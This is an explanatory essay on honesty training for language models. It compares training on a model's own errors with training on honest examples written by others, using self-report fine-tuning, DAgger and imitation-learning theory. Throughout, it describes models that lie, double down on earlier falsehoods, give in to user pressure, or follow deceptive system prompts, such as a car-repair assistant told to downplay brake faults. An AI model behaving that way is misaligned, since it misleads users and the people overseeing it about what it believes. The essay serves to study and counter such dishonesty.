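# Training language models to be honest on their own errors or on honest examples written by others

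## What on-policy and off-policy mean in honesty training

Honesty training is extra training that aims to make a language model state what it takes to be true, including about its own earlier answers. A language model is a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time. After the initial training, developers shape its behaviour by giving it texts to imitate or by rewarding some of its outputs. To train for honesty, they can let the model answer questions, find a mistake or contradiction in its answers, and train it on that episode together with a correction. They can also train it on examples of honest behaviour written by people or other models.

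Researchers usually call data from the model itself on-policy and data from elsewhere off-policy. But a single training example often mixes text from several sources, and papers differ on which part the label describes.

### Policies, sampling and training

A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) write it as π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. Sampling means drawing a response at random according to those probabilities, so repeating a prompt can produce different responses.

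Suppose we ask a model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. It correctly answers Canberra nine times and answers Sydney once. Its policy for this question assigns a probability of roughly 0.9 to Canberra and 0.1 to Sydney. It never answers Perth, but we'll assume that answer has a probability of one in ten thousand.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given target texts. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. For this model, the loss is 0.1 if the target is Canberra, 2.3 if it is Sydney and 9.2 if it is Perth, so SFT pushes hardest towards the texts to which the model gives the lowest probability. It raises the target's probability whether or not the target is true, so a model trained on the target Perth will learn to say Perth.

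Reinforcement learning (RL) samples the model's own outputs and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose the model is asked for the capital of Australia, and Canberra gets a reward of 1 while any other answer gets 0. If nine of ten samples are Canberra and one is Sydney, the average reward is 0.9. Each Canberra sample is slightly above that average and the Sydney sample is far below it, so training shifts probability from Sydney to Canberra. Perth almost never appears among the samples, so RL provides almost no training signal about it.

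Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, put the two objectives side by side. Both minimise an average:

- SFT: −E[log π(y | x)], with y drawn from an outside source
- RL: −E[A(x, y) · log π(y | x)], with y drawn from π itself

A is the advantage, meaning the reward for y compared with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. A can be negative, which lets RL push probability away from a bad answer, a mechanism that plain SFT lacks.

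KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The divergence between P and Q is zero when they agree everywhere. Suppose training turns the example model, Q, into a new model, P, that says Canberra half the time and Sydney half the time. The divergence is then about 0.5. If the new model instead says Canberra half the time and Perth half the time, the divergence is about 4.0, because the old model almost never said Perth. The two new models are wrong equally often, but the second has moved much further from the old one.

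Swapping P and Q changes the KL divergence. Chen and colleagues explain that SFT on ideal answers amounts to minimising KL(ideal ‖ model), while RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model amounts to minimising KL(model ‖ ideal). SFT therefore averages over what an ideal model would write, while RL averages over what the model being trained writes.

"On-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning. An Analytics India Magazine explainer, drawing on Richard Sutton's textbook, describes on-policy methods as those that improve the policy that makes the decisions. Off-policy methods improve a different policy from the one that generated the data. For language models, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* defines the terms in a way that fits most current usage. On-policy training samples text from the model being trained and scores it, while off-policy training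 has the model imitate outputs from an external source.

In the strict sense, on-policy text is sampled from the model being trained, with its current weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Text from a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model is off-policy. Many practitioners treat the distinction as a matter of degree. The course slides *From Policy Gradient to Actor-Critic methods* describe training data as "more or less off-policy", depending on how close it is to what the policy would produce.

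### Honesty, accuracy and belief

A model is accurate when its beliefs match the world, and honest when its statements match its beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of over 1,500 examples around this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each example includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, and neutral questions about the same fact to establish what the model believes. The model answers three of these questions, plus two indirect ones if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers disagree, the test records no belief.

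Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). So a training method that only teaches facts could get the example model to answer "Canberra" ten times in ten instead of nine, without changing how it answers when it has a reason to say "Sydney".

Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is an open question. In these experiments, belief means what the model takes to be true, and it is usually estimated from how often the model gives an answer under neutral questioning. In spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li sampled ten answers per question and used each answer's share as the measure of the model's belief in it. By that measure, the example model's belief is 0.9 in Canberra, 0.1 in Sydney and zero in Perth. Ten samples give only a coarse estimate. An answer with a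 true probability of one in twenty will be missing from all ten about 60 percent of the time, so a measured belief of zero doesn't show that the model never gives that answer.

A lie differs from an honest mistake in what the model believes. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) count a statement as a lie if the model that generated it believes it is false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Their example of an honest mistake is a model that believes Toronto is the capital of France and says so consistently across contexts. Ren and colleagues also require an intent to mislead, but they build that intent into the test scenarios and do not check for it separately.

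In the Australia example, the model lies if it plays a Sydney tourism officer and tells a visitor that Sydney is the capital. A different model that says Sydney nine times in ten under neutral questioning makes an honest mistake. The example model's one stray answer of Sydney has no motive behind it, but Wang and colleagues would still count it as a lie, since their definition covers a model that generally knows better and is temporarily confused. Few people would call a slip of the tongue a lie. Wang and colleagues use the wide definition because it picks out exactly those falsehoods that a developer could in principle detect using the model alone, with no outside source of truth.

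Admitting an error also differs from correcting it. If a model has wrongly said that Australia's capital is Sydney and a user asks whether that was true, the model admits the error by replying "No, my previous answer was false" and corrects it by replying "The capital is Canberra." It can do one without the other, by admitting the error and then proposing Melbourne, or by switching to Canberra without conceding that it gave a different answer before. It can also insist on Sydney. MASK has a category for this, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes as doubling down on a falsehood that the model generated earlier.

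Some experimental evidence suggests that training can improve one of these skills without the other. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples in which a response begins off topic, acknowledges the error and then answers properly. They then interfered with the model's internal activity to push its answers off topic. The more such examples the training mix contained, the more often the model broke off and tried again, but its success rate did not improve.

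### Turning errors into training examples

Dialogues built from a model's own errors, supplied errors or exposed contradictions can all take much the same format. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) introduced the clearest version, self-report fine-tuning (SRFT). SRFT is supervised fine-tuning on short dialogues in which the model answers a factual question, sometimes falsely, and then says truthfully whether the answer was true. The turn with the wrong answer is the error turn, and the later turn that admits the error is the admission turn.

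A model's own error is a wrong answer it produced when sampled. To build an example from one, a developer asks the model for the capital of Australia until it answers Sydney, keeps that answer, adds a user question such as "Was that answer correct?", and appends the admission "No, my previous answer was false." The dataset also needs the matching dialogue in which the model says Canberra and then confirms it. Without such dialogues, the model could do well by answering "No" every time. Li and colleagues used 385 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, to make 770 dialogues.

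A supplied error is a wrong answer that the developer takes from outside the model and places in the model's turn. Here the supplied error is "Perth", and the rest of the dialogue stays the same. Someone who read only the file could not tell which of the two errors the model had made.

Exposed contradictions take more work. Suppose the model says Australia's capital is Canberra, the user objects that it is surely Sydney, and the model agrees. *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar change, in which a model switched from correct to incorrect answers when it was only asked to correct itself. Canberra and Sydney can't both be right, so the developer knows that at least one answer is false without looking it up. The neutral samples, where nobody pushes back, then show which one the model believes. The model says Canberra in nine out of ten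 of them, so the developer treats the switch to Sydney as the error turn.

The developer can then choose between training targets. One is an admission placed after the switch, such as "I was wrong to change my answer; I still think it is Canberra," which teaches the model to admit the mistake after giving in. Another replaces the switch with a reply that keeps Canberra as the answer, so that the model learns not to give in when the user objects.

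A model can also contradict itself across two separate conversations. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 the same multiple-choice questions in two versions, one neutral and one implying that the user wanted to cause harm. They sampled the neutral version 20 times and kept the questions the model answered correctly at least 75 percent of the time. They counted the model as honest on a question if its accuracy on the second version was less than about 20 percentage points lower. The example model, at 90 percent on Canberra, would have to stay above roughly 70 percent to count as honest. They used these pairs only for testing, but a developer could collect training data the same way.

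All of this assumes that the objection is only pressure. If the user cites what looks like real evidence, changing one's mind may be reasonable. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts like "new evidence suggests" from MASK because they may change the belief that the test is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues add that a model may hold different beliefs in different contexts, in which case a contradiction does not prove a lie.

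### Four choices inside "on-policy data"

Whoever assembles such a dataset has to settle four things:

- who wrote the error
- who wrote the correction or admission
- whether the model learns to produce the error turn or only sees it
- whether the model believes the error

A model can write errors that it would not normally make. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had itself written, but it wrote them on request, as deliberately wrong answers to questions it would normally have got right. We therefore count them as supplied errors. Li and colleagues call them on-policy because training teaches the model to produce them, while Chaurasia and colleagues call the same method off-policy.

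The model being trained rarely writes the correction, even when it made the error. In SRFT, the correction comes from a stock of 16 to 19 set phrases. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for training models that carry out multi-step tasks, starts with the model's own attempts and has another model, GLM-5.2, label the errors and write short corrective instructions. The trained model learns to write such analyses and then does so in place of GLM-5.2. *ROSS* (2026) uses no correction. An annotator marks the smallest stretch of the model's own text that contains the error, and training skips that stretch and uses the rest as the target.

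An admission taken from a stock phrase is an honest demonstration, a training example whose target is an honest reply that the model did not produce unprompted. In the Sydney dialogue, the model's own wrong answer is on-policy and the stock admission that follows is off-policy, so it is misleading to call the whole dialogue "on-policy data".

The third choice is which parts of a dialogue count towards the loss in SFT. If the error turn counts, the model learns to give the wrong answer. The developer can instead mask that turn by setting its weight to zero, so that the error is only context for the admission. Suppose half of the dialogues about Australia have a wrong first answer and that turn counts. Training then pulls the model towards the half-Canberra, half-Perth policy from the KL example, or the half-Canberra, half-Sydney one if the errors are its own. Li and colleagues count both turns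 in standard SRFT and say that this deliberately lowers the model's accuracy. They also tested a version that masks the error turn.

A model can produce errors of its own that it doesn't believe, such as an occasional answer of "Sydney" to the Australia question. To get errors that the model did believe, Li and colleagues looked for very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, with the same wrong answer at least seven times. Chaurasia and colleagues studied uncertain cases by keeping questions that the model answered correctly between 40 and 80 percent of the time, a range that would exclude the Australia question, at 90 percent.

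If a model firmly believes its wrong answer, "Sydney", then training it to say "No, my previous answer was false" rewards a true statement that the model disbelieves, which is a lie from the model's perspective. Developers therefore have to decide whether the admission should follow the truth or the model's belief. This choice only arises when the model believes the error.

| Training data | Who wrote the error | Who wrote the correction | Does the model learn to produce the error? | Does the model believe the error? |
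|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, standard SRFT | GPT-4.1, asked for a wrong answer | Stock phrases | Yes | No |
| Chaurasia and colleagues, own errors | GPT-4.1, answering the question | Set truthful reply | Yes | Partly |
| Wang and colleagues, admissions of earlier lies | Claude Sonnet 3.7, under a deceptive instruction | Claude Sonnet 3.7, under an honesty instruction | No | No |
| *Endogenous Resistance* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | Not measured |
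| *SCOPE*, opening stage | The model in training | GLM-5.2 | No | Not measured |

### Cases in between

Some methods train a model on its own text, which makes the text on-policy, but use an outside source to score it. In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes a response, and a stronger model (the teacher) scores each token by how likely it would have been to write it. If the student writes that Australia's capital is Sydney, the teacher gives "Sydney" a low probability, and the student gets a penalty for that word. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with off-policy distillation, where the student imitates fixed texts from the teacher and never practises continuing from text it wrote itself.

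The most common borderline case is text from an earlier version of the model. Suppose a developer samples a few thousand errors, writes the admissions and starts training. The wrong answer "Sydney" may soon have dropped from one answer in ten to one in a hundred, but the training file still contains every "Sydney" sampled at the start. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting, the loss of skill on other tasks, when training on correct answers sampled once from the starting model, on answers resampled at the start of each pass through the data, and with RL, which samples at every step. Forgetting was still severe when answers were sampled only once, but resampling them on each pass reduced it to mild or none. So, at least for forgetting, the age of the text can matter as well as who wrote it.

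Thinking Machines Lab puts "on-policy" in quotation marks when it describes a similar case. To train the model Qwen3-8B on company documents without weakening its chat skills, its researchers mixed in chat replies that Qwen3-8B itself had written beforehand. These preserved the skills better than replies from the larger Qwen3-32B.

The same model can also write the training text under a different instruction. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the example model to insist that Sydney is the capital, and the model denies any error when a user asks. The developer adds a second instruction to be honest, and the model admits that Sydney was the wrong answer. The developer then deletes the added instruction and keeps the admission as the training target. The admission is an honest demonstration, and it is off-policy by the strict definition because the model would have kept denying the error without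 the added instruction. But the wording is the model's own, and it is probably much closer to what the model would normally write than an admission written by someone else.

Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 generate about 10,000 system prompts that induce deception, such as one telling a car-repair assistant to play down brake problems. They then added an honesty instruction and collected the model's honest replies as training data. They tested the resulting training in five settings. Two used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released, so the replies came from the model being trained. Two used versions of Sonnet 3.7 that had been further trained to lie or to hide what they knew, so the replies came from an earlier version of the model. The last used a model built on Claude Haiku 3.5, so the replies came from a different model. An average over the five settings therefore mixes three different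 relations between the model and its training data.

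## The distribution-shift argument for training on a model's own errors

The main theoretical reason to train on a model's own errors comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's decisions. For example, a self-driving car might learn from recordings of a careful driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge. When the car eventually drifts a little, it is in a situation that its training didn't cover. Researchers call this difference between the situations in training and those the trained model encounters distribution shift, or covariate shift.

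The same argument applies to a language model that learns honesty from flawless examples. It has four premises:

- the model's earlier replies become part of its later input
- flawless examples leave out the situations that follow a mistake
- the model behaves worse in situations that its training left out
- someone can supply the right reply for those situations

If all four premises hold, a developer should let the model make its own mistakes and train it on the right reply to each. The premise about earlier replies is safe to assume, since a language model generates each reply from the conversation so far. The other three hold only in some settings.

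### How mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner's mistakes can compound, because its decisions affect the inputs it gets later. Let T be the number of decisions in a task. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice, averaged over situations on the expert's own path. Each decision costs between 0 and 1. For plain imitation, which means SFT on the expert's decisions:

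extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T²ε

The chance of at least one mistake in T decisions is at most Tε. After a mistake, the learner may be in an unfamiliar situation and get every later decision wrong, for a total of at most T mistakes. Multiplying the two gives a bound of T²ε on the expected number of mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, then considered a learner whose error rate ε is measured in the situations that it reaches itself:

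extra cost compared with the expert ≤ uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. It is 1 if the cost counts only disagreements with the expert, and it stays small if the expert can recover within a few steps. If the expert can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

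With ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the extra cost of a 20-step task is at most 4 under plain imitation and at most 0.2 under the second bound. For a two-step task, the figures are 0.04 and 0.02. These are upper bounds, but real tasks can come fairly close to them. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula, which gives about 1.9 expected mistakes over 20 steps and 0.03 over two.

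The two values of ε need not be equal, because the learner's own situations may be harder. With 20 steps, the second bound would be as bad as the first only if the learner's error rate in those situations reached 0.2. With two steps, an error rate of 0.02 would be enough.

### DAgger, step by step

To get a low error rate in the learner's own situations, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

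1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's decisions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. For every situation the learner reached, the expert gives the decision that they would have made there.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and retrains the learner on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the version that does best on a validation test.

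Suppose we apply DAgger to the question about Australia's capital. The model answers "Sydney", and a user asks whether that was correct. The expert labels the first turn "Canberra" and the second "No, my previous answer was false". The model trains on both labels but never on its own "Sydney", so DAgger corresponds to honesty training with a masked error turn. Training on a file of errors sampled once from the starting model corresponds to a single round of DAgger.

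The guarantee requires that the number of rounds grow roughly in proportion to uT, that any help the expert gives in performing the task fade out, and that some policy available to the learner do well on all the collected situations together. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), which large neural networks don't have.

### Short dialogues and the coverage argument

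An SRFT dialogue has two model turns, so T is 2 and compounding hardly matters. T would be much larger if it counted tokens instead of turns, but compounding would still matter little, because nearly all of the decision in a stock admission is in the opening "Yes" or "No", and the remaining words follow from it.

Compounding errors matter more in long conversations and in agent tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far a student model's work histories were from those of the expert it had learned to imitate. On software tasks, the distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising.

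A different argument, about coverage, still applies to two-turn honesty data. Flawless demonstrations never show the model responding after it has made a mistake. Suppose that in every demonstration the model names Canberra as Australia's capital and then, when asked, confirms that this was correct. A model can fit that data perfectly by always answering "Yes" to the second question. If it still answers "Sydney" in ten of every hundred conversations, it will say that Sydney was correct in all ten, even though its second answer is right 90 percent of the time overall.

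A model that never admits a mistake can still satisfy the T²ε bound. On the demonstrations, its error rate is 0.1 on the first turn and zero on the second, so ε is 0.05 and T²ε is 0.2. The model meets this bound exactly, with ten wrong answers and ten false confirmations per hundred conversations. Its average number of errors is small because its first answer is rarely wrong.

But coverage only requires that the data contain some errors. A dialogue with the supplied error "Perth" also teaches the model that "Yes" is sometimes wrong. The case for using the model's own errors also assumes that learning to admit that "Perth" was wrong, an answer the model would almost never give, does not fully prepare it to admit that "Sydney" was wrong. Self-correction experiments have found such a gap between the errors in the training data and those the trained model makes, but its size for admissions has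 to be measured.

### When demonstrations are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation often avoids the T² growth. They analysed it with the log loss, which SFT already uses, and with an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation. Given n demonstrations:

extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest possible total cost of the task, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The bound depends on T only through R, which grows with T if every step can add to the cost.

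The proof counts whole demonstrations instead of single decisions. The learner and the expert follow the same path until the learner first departs from it, so the probability of any departure is the same whichever of them is acting. Suppose a model has seen enough demonstrations that it departs from the expert in only one in a hundred 20-turn conversations. Its extra loss is at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, the same figure as for labels on the learner's own situations. The older bound of 4 is still correct for an error rate of 0.01 per turn, but at that rate the model may depart from the expert in up to 20 in a hundred conversations.

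Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this in general, even one that asks the expert about the learner's own situations. Their result requires a learner that can represent the expert's policy and that shares its parameters across steps, as language models do. In their most language-like experiment, closing brackets in the right order, errors did grow with length, which they attribute to longer tasks needing a more complex policy.

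One of Foster and colleagues' constructed examples favours learning from one's own mistakes even at T = 2. The expert's first move is very hard to copy, but a bad first move is easy to correct. Plain imitation has to master the first move. DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction, and the number of attempts this takes doesn't depend on how hard the first move is. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but honesty training may resemble it. A model can't learn every fact, but it might learn to admit a wrong answer whenever it can tell the answer was wrong.

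The comparison also depends on whether the developer pays per demonstration or per labelled decision. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted labelled decisions. Their algorithm asks the expert about one situation from each of the learner's attempts. Ignoring constant factors, it has a better guarantee than plain imitation if a correction costs less than R/u times as much as a demonstrated decision. With u = 1 and a loss of up to 1 per turn, that ratio is 20 for a 20-turn conversation and 2 for a two-turn dialogue. In simulated robot tasks, the algorithm often matched plain imitation with half as many labels. Li and Zhang also gave an example in which starting with demonstrations and then adding corrections beats using either alone.

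The case for training on the learner's own situations is stronger when the expert is imperfect. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose choice is replaced by noise with probability η at each step, while the learner tries to match the expert without the noise. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed over T steps grows by a factor of (1 − η)^−(T+2). If η is 0.1, that factor is about 1.5 for two steps, 10 for 20 steps and 46,000 for 100. With labels on the learner's own situations, the number grows only with the square of T. So annotators who mislabel one admission in ten would do little harm of this kind in two-turn data.

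Their experiments show that sampling from the learner isn't enough by itself. A small model had to learn to add 31 numbers step by step from an expert that made an error with probability 0.2 at each token. With SFT or standard on-policy distillation, the model learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. It reached perfect accuracy with a variant in which it always wrote its most likely text during training. When the expert made no errors, the model learned fastest with SFT.

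### Corrections for language-model agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, sort training methods by who writes the situation and who writes the target. Their scheme carries over to honesty data:

| Method | Who writes the situation | Who writes the target | Honesty example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Expert | Expert | "Canberra", then a written confirmation |
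| DAgger | Learner, with help from the expert early on | Expert | The model's own "Sydney", then a written admission |
| On-policy distillation | Learner | Learner, scored by a teacher | The model's own "Sydney" and its own reply, scored word by word |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner | Learner, scored by a reward | The model's own "Sydney" and its own reply, rewarded if true |

They tested all four on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. In their version of DAgger, either the student or a stronger teacher acts at each turn, and the teacher's choice is always the training target. The teacher acts less often as training goes on.

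A 4-billion-parameter student solved 11.2 percent of the tasks before training. It solved 11.6 percent after RL, 22.9 percent after SFT, 23.4 percent after on-policy distillation and 27.3 percent after DAgger. The RL run used a much smaller set of training tasks, so its low score is weak evidence against RL. An 8-billion-parameter student showed the same ranking, with 23.4 percent for SFT and 29.8 percent for DAgger.

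Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how far the 4-billion-parameter student was from the teacher in situations the student itself reached. During SFT, the KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This supports the premise that a model does worse where its training data has gaps, at least over many turns.

Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler scheme. The student starts a task, and at a random turn the expert takes over and finishes it. The expert isn't told that another model wrote the earlier steps. The researchers trained only on successful attempts and computed the loss only on the expert's turns. A 32-billion-parameter student initially solved 31.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Further training on 3,000 ordinary expert demonstrations raised this to 36.0 percent, and a similar number of examples, including 961 of the mixed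 attempts, raised it to 40.0 percent.

When the student's turns were also included in the loss, the score was 31.8 percent, and nearly all of the gain disappeared. For a 7-billion-parameter student, including them made no difference. The larger model's result suggests that a model's own mistakes can be useful as context even when training the model to reproduce them is harmful. But these tasks have dozens of turns and reward working code, so they are only indirect evidence about training a model to admit an error in a two-turn conversation.

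### Weaknesses of on-policy feedback

On-policy distillation can also preserve a habit that honesty training is meant to remove. Di, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* what a student converges to when it learns from several teachers. They treat the starting model as another teacher if training penalises movement away from it. Off-policy distillation leads to an average of the teachers' probabilities, while on-policy distillation leads to their geometric mean, which is calculated by multiplying the probabilities, taking a root and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

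Suppose an honest teacher admits a wrong answer with probability 0.9, while the starting model does so with probability 0.001. If the teacher and the starting model have equal weight, the off-policy student admits the error 45 percent of the time and the on-policy student only 9 percent. If the starting model instead admits errors half the time, the on-policy student does slightly better, admitting the error 75 percent of the time compared with 70 percent for the off-policy student.

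A teacher's feedback may also be least effective in long tasks, even though the compounding argument for it is strongest there. Di and colleagues cite evidence that a teacher's guidance helps less as the student's text gets longer. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that scoring more of the student's tokens brings progressively smaller gains.

### Who plays the expert

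Finally, the argument assumes that someone can supply the right reply. In the driving example, the right way to steer depends only on where the car is, but an honest reply also depends on what the speaker believes. Suppose two models have both just said that Australia's capital is Sydney, and one believes it while the other believes the capital is Canberra. Their conversations are identical, but the honest answer to "Do you believe that?" is "Yes" for the first and "No" for the second. An annotator who sees only the text can't tell which answer is right.

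The model could serve as its own expert. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a form of on-policy distillation in which a single model is both student and teacher, but only the teacher sees extra information, such as a verified answer. If the teacher were shown "Canberra", it would probably reject "Sydney". As with a stock admission, this trains honesty only if the student already believes the answer is Canberra. A developer could instead show the teacher the answers the student gives under neutral questioning, so that the labels reflect what the student believes.

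The theoretical case for plain imitation is also weaker when the expert labels by the truth, because a learner without the relevant knowledge can't reproduce the expert's choices. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting loss misspecification error and notes that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) that under misspecification, errors can again grow with length, even with the log loss. On-policy labels don't fully solve this, because any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including DAgger-style methods, can in the worst case fall short of the best available policy by a factor proportional to length.

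Labels that follow the model's belief avoid this problem but can go out of date. DAgger retrains on every label it has collected, which is safe as long as the expert's judgement stays fixed. Suppose a model believes in the first round that Sydney is Australia's capital, so its honest reply is "Yes, I believe that was correct." If later training changes its belief to Canberra, training on the old label teaches it to lie. The developer would have to measure the model's beliefs again in each round and relabel the earlier dialogues.

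## Learning signal and belief: which examples can make a model more honest

The distribution-shift argument is about which situations the training data should cover. Within any situation, an example can still be useless because the model already gives the target reply, or harmful because the target conflicts with what the model believes. Training can also damage unrelated knowledge. These problems are reasons to prefer some sources of data over others, but not all of them favour the model's own errors.

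### Replies the model already gives

Before writing a token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write. It turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

If the target token is t, the SFT loss is:

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ exp(z_j)

Its derivative with respect to the target's own logit is:

∂L/∂z_t = −1 + p_t = −(1 − p_t)

The gradient on the target token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose the target is the "No" that opens an admission of error. If the model has answered "Perth" and would already admit the error with probability 0.99, the gradient is 0.01. If it has answered "Sydney" and would admit the error with probability 0.05, the gradient is 0.95, which is 95 times as large.

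RL learns slowly when the model almost always or almost never admits its errors. If an admission earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward equals the probability of an admission, p, and its derivative with respect to the logit of p is p(1 − p). This derivative peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 at p = 0.05 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in December 2025 that honesty training transfers to new situations only if the model would have been dishonest in the training setting before the training. The evidence for transfer comes from Marks's own group, where Wang, Treutlein and colleagues found that training on self-reports raised the average honesty rate across five unfamiliar test settings from 27 to 52 percent. The evidence for the condition comes from SRFT. Before training, the model already told the truth about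 its first answer every time, even when the researchers had inserted a wrong one. Training it only on the admission turn then had roughly no effect on later tests. Marks learned of this result in private correspondence.

The two studies differ in their models, data and tests, so comparing them doesn't isolate the condition that Marks proposes. Standard SRFT is also hard to reconcile with the rule, because it changed behaviour on later tests even though the model was fully honest in the admission turn when training began. Perhaps training on the error turn creates dishonesty that training on the admission turn then corrects, since a model learning to say "Perth" may also start to defend that answer. The rule would then hold, but only if it counts dishonesty that the training itself introduced.

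The factor of 95 is a better guide to how examples compare within the same mix than to how separate datasets compare. Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a dataset made up entirely of easy examples can still move the weights.

A more serious problem is that a large gradient shows only that the model assigned the target a low probability. The target might be an honest reply that the model has been withholding, or a claim it has no reason to believe, such as that Perth is Australia's capital.

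### When the writer and the model know different things

A reply that was honest when a person wrote it can be dishonest when a model learns to repeat it. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described how this happens when the person and the model know different things. If the person confidently states a fact that the model lacks, the model can only imitate them by guessing and sounding just as sure. If the model knows more than the person, it learns to ask for information it doesn't need.

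John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to factual questions in a 2023 talk. His example, as reported by The Decoder, was a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. Training on the answer, *Solo*, teaches a model that already knows the title to say what it knows, but teaches a model that doesn't know it to make up a title. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) added the reverse case, in which a model that copies another model's replies may learn to say "I don't know" when it does know, because the other model didn't.

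Schulman proposed using both kinds of training. Imitation can teach a model how to express doubt or admit an error, and RL can then teach it when to do so. Goldberg noted that RL can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, so the model may need some imitation training first.

Readers of the essay raised two objections. One was that training all of a model's weights could add the missing fact, as the initial training did for other facts. The other was that OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments found fewer made-up facts after SFT than after RL, although another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model.

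Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran experiments relevant to the first objection. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different prompts, recording its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They used the results to sort facts into four levels by how well the model knew them, then trained a separate copy of the model on facts from each level. They tested all the copies on the same set of facts, none of which were in the training data.

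| Facts in the training data | Did the model already give the right answer? | Test accuracy at the best stopping point | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always, as its most likely answer | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes, as its most likely answer | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never | 37.5% | 25.8% |

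The model could learn unknown facts, but it learned them slowly and became less accurate on facts it already knew. After 50 passes over unknown facts, it answered 55.8 percent of "highly known" test questions correctly, down from 95.6 percent at the best stopping point. In a related experiment, accuracy also fell on types of question that the training data didn't include. For example, learning where a place is located could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

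The table also shows a limit of the gradient argument. Facts the model always got right were less useful than facts it sometimes got right, as the argument predicts. But unknown facts, which have the largest gradients, made the worst training data.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a dataset where half the facts were unknown. At the best stopping point, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0 to 61.8 percent. However, it answered only 58.7 percent of the questions, so it got about 36 in every hundred right, compared with 43 before. It therefore failed to answer some questions it could have got right. With this change, longer training no longer reduced accuracy on the answered questions. All of these results come from a single model.

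Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model can't work out the right reply to an unfamiliar training question, it can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of reply such questions usually get. It would then give that kind of reply to unfamiliar questions later.

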